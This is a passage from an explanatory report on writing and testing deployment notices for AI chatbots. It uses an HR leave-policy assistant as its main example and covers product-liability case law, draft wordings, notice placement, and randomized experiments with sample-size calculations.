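The two results are compatible because the cases involved different questions. Walters had to show that Riehl would reasonably have believed the story, and Riehl didn't believe it. Moffatt did believe the airline's chatbot, with good reason, since a company should know its own fares. An employee who asks her employer's chatbot about the company's leave policy is in a position much more like Moffatt's. The law on employment contracts differs from the law on airline customers, but an HR department would be unwise to assume that a footer makes her responsible for the chatbot's errors.

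### When a warning is not enough

Warnings have a longer history in product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It distinguishes instructions, which tell people how to use a product safely, from warnings, which alert them to its risks. A product can be defective because its instructions or its warnings are inadequate. The distinction is close to the one between user-focused and system-focused wording.

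Courts have no formula for deciding whether a warning is "adequate". They look at what the text covers, whether the expected users can understand it, and whether its tone matches the danger. A person who sues must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Many American courts make this easier by presuming that she would have read and followed it. Compliance experiments give little support to that presumption, since most of Smith's students skipped the antistatic tether even when given the full label.

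An adequate warning does not excuse every design. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of leaving a significant part of the risk to a warning. The hierarchy of controls follows the same order. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic in Texas was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he tried to fit it on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned him never to do this because it could cause severe injury or death. The label named the hazard, the consequence and the precaution, as the research on warnings recommends. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer tyre design was available.

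European law is similar. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Neither regime would help our employee, since both mainly cover injury and property damage and she has lost only some leave. The principle matters more for a chatbot that gives drug doses. Courts are still working out when AI software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother who sued over her son's suicide to proceed with product claims about the design of a companion chatbot app. Some lawmakers are also moving from requiring notices to regulating design. The New York law that Governor Hochul signed in October prohibits a dozen kinds of companion chatbot feature for users under 18 from January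 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Writing for the judge

Each new lawsuit gives companies a reason to add a line to their warnings. An injured person will point to the one risk that the label left out, while hardly anyone sues over a label that lists too many. This can produce long documents, such as the Medication Guides that come with some American drugs.

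Lawyers also have reasons to prefer general wording. "May be inaccurate" covers every error the chatbot makes and never goes out of date. "Often gets carry-over limits wrong" helps the employee more, but it is written evidence that the company knew about the fault and left the chatbot running. A claimant could use it to argue that the company should have connected the chatbot to the HR database.

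Courts do not always reward companies for adding warnings. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned in a propane fire argued that the warnings on the gas cylinders should have covered more dangers. A federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item" and that longer labels take readers more time and effort. According to the Restatement, warnings about obvious risks can also weaken the rest. A vague notice may be legally inadequate too, so a notice written only for a company's lawyers may not protect the company or its users.

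Even so, a notice written for legal reasons can inform some people. Three in ten adults in Kelley and colleagues' survey did not say that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so a general sentence might tell them something new. The warning that helped people recognise falsehoods in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also resembled a legal footer. That is a useful effect for one line of text, if it lasts beyond the first few sessions. It is a reason to keep a general sentence such as "Outputs may be inaccurate" when the company has nothing better to put there, but the sentence takes up space that a specific instruction could use.

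## How should a deployment notice be written and tested?

The company with the HR chatbot starts by putting "AI can make mistakes. Check important info." under every answer about leave and benefits. The HR department has to find out which answers are wrong before it can write anything more specific.

### Finding the weak area

Microsoft makes an assistant of this kind, the Employee Self-Service Agent, and uses it internally. According to Microsoft, its HR professionals rated questions and answers by hand for accuracy during development. A smaller employer can do the same with questions its employees really ask, sorted by topic.

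Suppose eight of the 20 answers about carry-over are wrong, but hardly any of the answers on other topics are. With only 20 answers, the true error rate for carry-over could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. These results are enough to call carry-over a weak area, but not to print "wrong 40% of the time" on a notice.

The reviewers should also look for answers that leave something out. Britain's Government Digital Service has raised the accuracy of its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, from 76% to 90%. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that an "inaccurate" answer often deals with only part of the question. An HR assistant could correctly say that new parents get 16 weeks of leave but omit that they have to apply eight weeks ahead. An employee who checks the number will find it correct and still miss the deadline. The notice for that topic should ask employees to read the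 conditions.

### Three drafts

Here are three replacements for the footer.

- System-focused: "This assistant can give wrong answers about leave and benefits."
- User-focused: "Check the leave policy before you book."
- Full: "Check the carry-over limit in the leave policy before booking. The assistant may quote last year's limit, and HR will refuse the extra days."

The system-focused draft adds almost nothing to the old footer, because every answer this assistant gives is about leave or benefits. The user-focused draft is short and tells employees what to open and when. The full draft adds the weak area and the consequence. It is 24 words long, but the first ten are the instruction, so an employee who stops reading there still knows what to do.

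The evidence for the full draft varies from clause to clause.

**"Check … in the leave policy."** The case for an instruction rests mainly on an analogy with Smith's labels for installing computer memory. The evidence from AI notices covers only preference, since Kelley and colleagues found that people like instructions more than warnings. There is better evidence for naming the place to check, because links to sources made people less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. "The leave policy" should therefore be a link to the right paragraph.

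**"The carry-over limit" and "may quote last year's limit."** Cabrera and colleagues found that notes on an AI's weak areas helped people correct it, although none of the systems they tested was a chatbot. Users can't tell from "may" how often the error happens, and one of Kelley's respondents wanted to know "What % of errors are found?" The company could put "8 wrong out of 20 in our November test" on the linked page, where it is easy to update. It should avoid "rarely" and "commonly", since patients badly misjudged such words on medicines.

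The evidence for the phrase "before booking" is also by analogy. Patients understood "in the morning" better than "twice daily", and hospital staff dismissed alerts that appeared while they were doing something else.

The clause **"HR will refuse the extra days"** has the weakest support. Naming a health effect seemed to help soft drink warnings, but the evidence was thin, and Kıyak, Nahar, Bo and their colleagues tested chatbot notices that named no consequence. If the notice has to be shorter, this is the clause to cut. It must also be true, so if HR would approve the days and dock her pay in January, the notice should say that instead.

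The full draft omits "AI can make mistakes" because most people already believe it, and OpenAI's version of the warning had no detectable effect on medical students' decisions. The warning may still help someone who is new to these tools, so it belongs in the first-use message.

### First use

The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes several ways the team tried to give that message. A few lines on the start page didn't work well enough, and neither did a separate "before you start" page. The designers ended up with chat messages that appear one at a time, followed by a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than in earlier tests. The team had also changed the test question, so the new messages may not explain all of the improvement.

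The misunderstandings found in this research are more useful to an HR department than the percentage. Some people thought the answers had to be right because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought that any error would be their own fault for asking badly, or that they would spot it. Employees could easily believe the same of an assistant that uses their company's policies, so the first message should correct them: "This assistant writes its answers from our policies, but it can still get them wrong."

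GOV.UK Chat's designers described errors as a limitation of all generative AI so that users wouldn't think the tool was unusually bad. This description is fair for invented facts in general, but it would be misleading for an HR assistant with a known fault of its own.

The phone app now has three introductory screens, one of which covers mistakes and checking. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) claims that shortening the text did not make it less clear, but gives no figures.

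### Beside the risky answer

Microsoft's agent can show a notice on the landing page and another after answers. For the one after answers, Microsoft's setup guide suggests "Check sources for accuracy". The company deploying the agent writes a single text there for every topic, so any mention of carry-over would also appear under answers about dental cover.

That slot is also blank until the company fills it in, but a badge marking answers from an "official source" needs no setup. An employer that accepts the defaults gives its staff a reason to trust each answer and no reminder to check it. The badge is accurate about the source, but a model can still misread it. In Microsoft's own example, an employee asks for her company code and gets her manager's.

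The guide also describes how HR can write a fixed answer, such as "You can carry over five days this year", which the agent will show word for word to anyone who asks about carry-over. This is better than a notice because employees don't have to check the answer, though someone in HR has to update it every year.

Where a fixed answer isn't possible, the full notice should appear under carry-over answers, ideally with the relevant sentence of the policy quoted above it. A flag without an instruction may not be enough. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that uses a second AI model to review each chatbot answer and flag problems such as overconfidence. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change. The flags described the problem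 and rated its severity, so users still had to work out what to do.

The extension also labels the remaining answers as having no detected issues. An HR assistant should not copy this label, because it would reassure employees about answers whose errors the second model missed.

### At the moment of decision

Microsoft's agent can offer an employee a form pre-filled with details from the chat. This saves typing, but it could also copy a wrong carry-over figure from the agent's answer into her leave request. The company should leave that field empty and put "Check the carry-over limit in the leave policy before booking" beside it. If the form can fetch the limit from the HR database, it should show the limit instead of the instruction.

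Sources disagree on whether a footer should stay under all other answers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a guide for its designers, requires an approved disclaimer on all AI-generated content. Reviewers score each design from 0 to 3 on several criteria, and a 0 or 1 on overreliance fails the design regardless of its other scores. Putting disclaimers on only some parts of the interface is one sign of a 1. Kelley and colleagues advise against showing regular users the same warning every time. Neither source has evidence of what users do, since Kelley and colleagues measured what people like and Microsoft's guide cites no test.

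A company that wants a footer for legal or design reasons can at least make it useful: "Answers can be wrong. Open the linked policy to check." The footer would also cover answers that have no specific notice, which employees might otherwise assume are approved.

| Place | Text | When employees see it |
|---|---|---|
| First use | "This assistant writes its answers from our policies, but it can get them wrong or leave out conditions." | Once, and again when the company changes the model |
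| Under a carry-over answer | The full notice, with the policy sentence quoted | Only with those answers |
| Booking form | "Check the carry-over limit in the leave policy before booking." | At each booking |
| Under other answers | A link to the policy, with or without the footer | Always |

Someone should then open the assistant on a phone, because Microsoft warns that the disclaimer and badge in its agent may not display as expected on mobile devices.

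### The lunch menu and the blood thinner

Employees also ask Microsoft's agent where their favourite dish is on the menu. If 2% of those answers are wrong and a wrong one leads to a ten-minute walk, the average loss is 12 seconds per answer. Opening the menu to check takes longer than that, so these answers should carry no notice. If an employee asks the same assistant whether the soup contains nuts, it should reply "Ask the kitchen staff" instead of giving an AI answer. One notice for a whole product works badly because the stakes depend on the question.

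Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks a pharmacy's assistant whether she can take ibuprofen. She can't tell whether the answer is right, and a wrong one could lead to serious bleeding. The assistant should show a notice instead of an answer, with a phone number: "Ask our pharmacist before you take ibuprofen. Don't stop your blood thinner unless the pharmacist tells you to." The second sentence is there because a warning can make people avoid a drug they need, as safety warnings about the stop-smoking drug varenicline may have done.

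### What companies have tested

The Government Digital Service has published more than most organisations about its AI assistant, GOV.UK Chat. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670. It reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the assistant useful and that people appreciated the source links. It does not report how often people opened those links or acted on a wrong answer. The team compared four answer speeds with 144 participants, but its list of methods does not include a similar comparison of notices.

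Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a framework for product teams, suggests measuring task accuracy, time on task and satisfaction to test features that help users check AI output. Microsoft's target for its own agent is at least 40% fewer support tickets. That target could make a good notice look bad, because every employee who follows the advice "Ask HR if you are unsure" may add a ticket.

### A test the employer can run

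The company picks two notices, say the old footer and the full draft, and randomly assigns each employee to one of them. Both should appear in the same place and type size. If the new wording also moves to the booking form, the company won't know whether the wording or the location caused any difference.

Each employee then spends ten minutes booking leave for an invented colleague, so that no one loses real holiday to a planted error. The employee asks the assistant five questions and fills in the form. The assistant answers four correctly. On the fifth, about carrying over unused leave, it gives a random half of employees the correct limit and the other half last year's. The company can then see whether a notice makes people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. Since most answers are correct, the exercise is also closer to normal use than Nahar and colleagues' experiment was.

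Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's answers and logged what 77 people did. People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to copy whole paragraphs and not read the task properly. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately, and recording whether each check succeeded.

| Outcome | What the company records |
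|---|---|
| Doubt | How likely she thinks it is that the answer was right, asked after she submits the form |
| Attempted check | Whether she opened the leave policy before submitting |
| Successful check | Whether she opened it and entered the right limit |
| Reliance | Whether she entered the assistant's figure |

The question about doubt has to come last, because asking it earlier would itself be a warning. The log should count visits to the policy by any route, including the intranet's search box. Employees should know about the logging, and managers should see results only for whole groups.

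Asking people whether they noticed a notice is a poor way to test it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 of the 509 people who saw no AI label said afterwards that they had seen one.

People are probably more careful in an exercise than at work, so the company should also count how often employees open the policy before making real bookings, without planting any errors.

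### How many people?

Say that 15% of employees now open the policy, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 20%. The number of people it needs for each notice is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates of checking. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the notices were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference five times in 100. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size 80 times in 100.

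With rates of 15% and 20%, the square bracket is 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 115. Multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives 902, so the company needs about 900 people per notice.

| Rise in checking | People per notice |
|---|---|
| 15% to 20% | about 900 |
| 15% to 25% | about 250 |
| 15% to 30% | about 120 |
| 25% to 30% | about 1,250 |

The last row matters because 15% is a guess. In the 2025 experiment with clickable sources, people opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). If employees behave similarly, the company needs the larger sample.

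Asking each person several risky questions reduces the required sample only partly, because some people always check and others never do. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.5, four risky questions each would cut the sample from 900 to about 560, compared with 225 if the answers were uncorrelated. Someone who catches an early error will also be on guard for the rest.

Comparing two new notices with the old footer raises the number to about 1,100 per notice, since each extra comparison is another chance of a fluke. An organisation with many drafts could use an adaptive trial, in which an algorithm changes the random assignment as results come in. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ran one with 6,000 people and a simulated social media feed of true and false posts (*Helping users to assess content online*). An adaptive trial could also test when to show the notice.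 *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared a briefing before the task with warnings during the conversation, but with ordinary random assignment.

Most employers are too small to run a trial this large. If a company with 300 employees showed each notice to 150 of them, a rise from 15% would need to reach about 28% to be reliably detected. The company would learn more from watching ten people use the assistant. If a problem affects 30% of users, such as not realising that "leave policy" is a link, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will run into it. The company that sells the assistant could run the large trial across many of its customers.

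### Reading the result

The exercise gives half the employees a wrong limit, which is probably far more than the live assistant does, so the company has to adjust the result. In an invented example, among people who get a wrong answer, the full notice cuts the share who book the wrong number of days from 80% to 70%. It also raises the share who book the wrong number or give up after a right answer from 5% to 7%.

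If the live assistant gets the limit wrong 40% of the time, the notice prevents 40 errors and causes 12 in every 1,000 bookings. If the company fixes the assistant so that only 5% of its answers are wrong, the same notice prevents five errors and causes 19, so the company should remove it.

A test with 450 people in each half could easily miss the harm, because a rise from 5% to 7% could be due to chance. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest rise consistent with the data.

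### The repeat

The company should run the exercise again after about four weeks of ordinary use, because students in Vance and colleagues' trial became much less responsive to an unchanging warning within three weeks. Todkar also calls for tests of repeated exposure. One of Kelley's respondents described a similar change in their own behavior: "At first I would check the results of AI."

Employees who took part in the first round have learned that the assistant makes mistakes, so the second round needs people who have seen the notice every day but have not done the exercise. Testing two notices on two dates, with 900 people per notice each time, takes 3,600 people. If that is too many, the company should drop the first round, because a notice that works only in its first week is of little use.

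A company that launches an agent in stages should still assign notices at random within each stage. Microsoft, for example, released its agent in Britain and Canada first, then in India, then in the United States and elsewhere. If each stage had a different notice, differences between countries could be mistaken for effects of the wording.

### When no wording will do

Employees have no way to check some answers. If the assistant forecasts an employee's pension from payroll records that she can't open, the notice "Check your records" is useless. Either HR has to check the forecast before she sees it, or the assistant has to show the salary and years of service it used so that she can compare them with what she knows.

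Sometimes a check is possible but not worth the effort. An employee who asks for a summary of a 60-page benefits handbook would have to read the handbook to be sure that the summary is right. In such cases, the company can limit what the assistant does. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested GOV.UK Chat and found it helpful for pointing people to the right guidance, though perhaps still limited in accuracy. An HR assistant could answer a question about dental cover with only a link to the right page of the handbook.

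The limits of a notice are clearest when errors are severe. Suppose 1,000 patients ask an assistant about a dose and 20 get a wrong answer. Even if a notice persuaded half of those 20 to check, and every check succeeded, ten would still take the wrong dose. A pharmacist who approved each answer before the patient saw it would probably catch more of the errors, and patients would not have to check the answers themselves.
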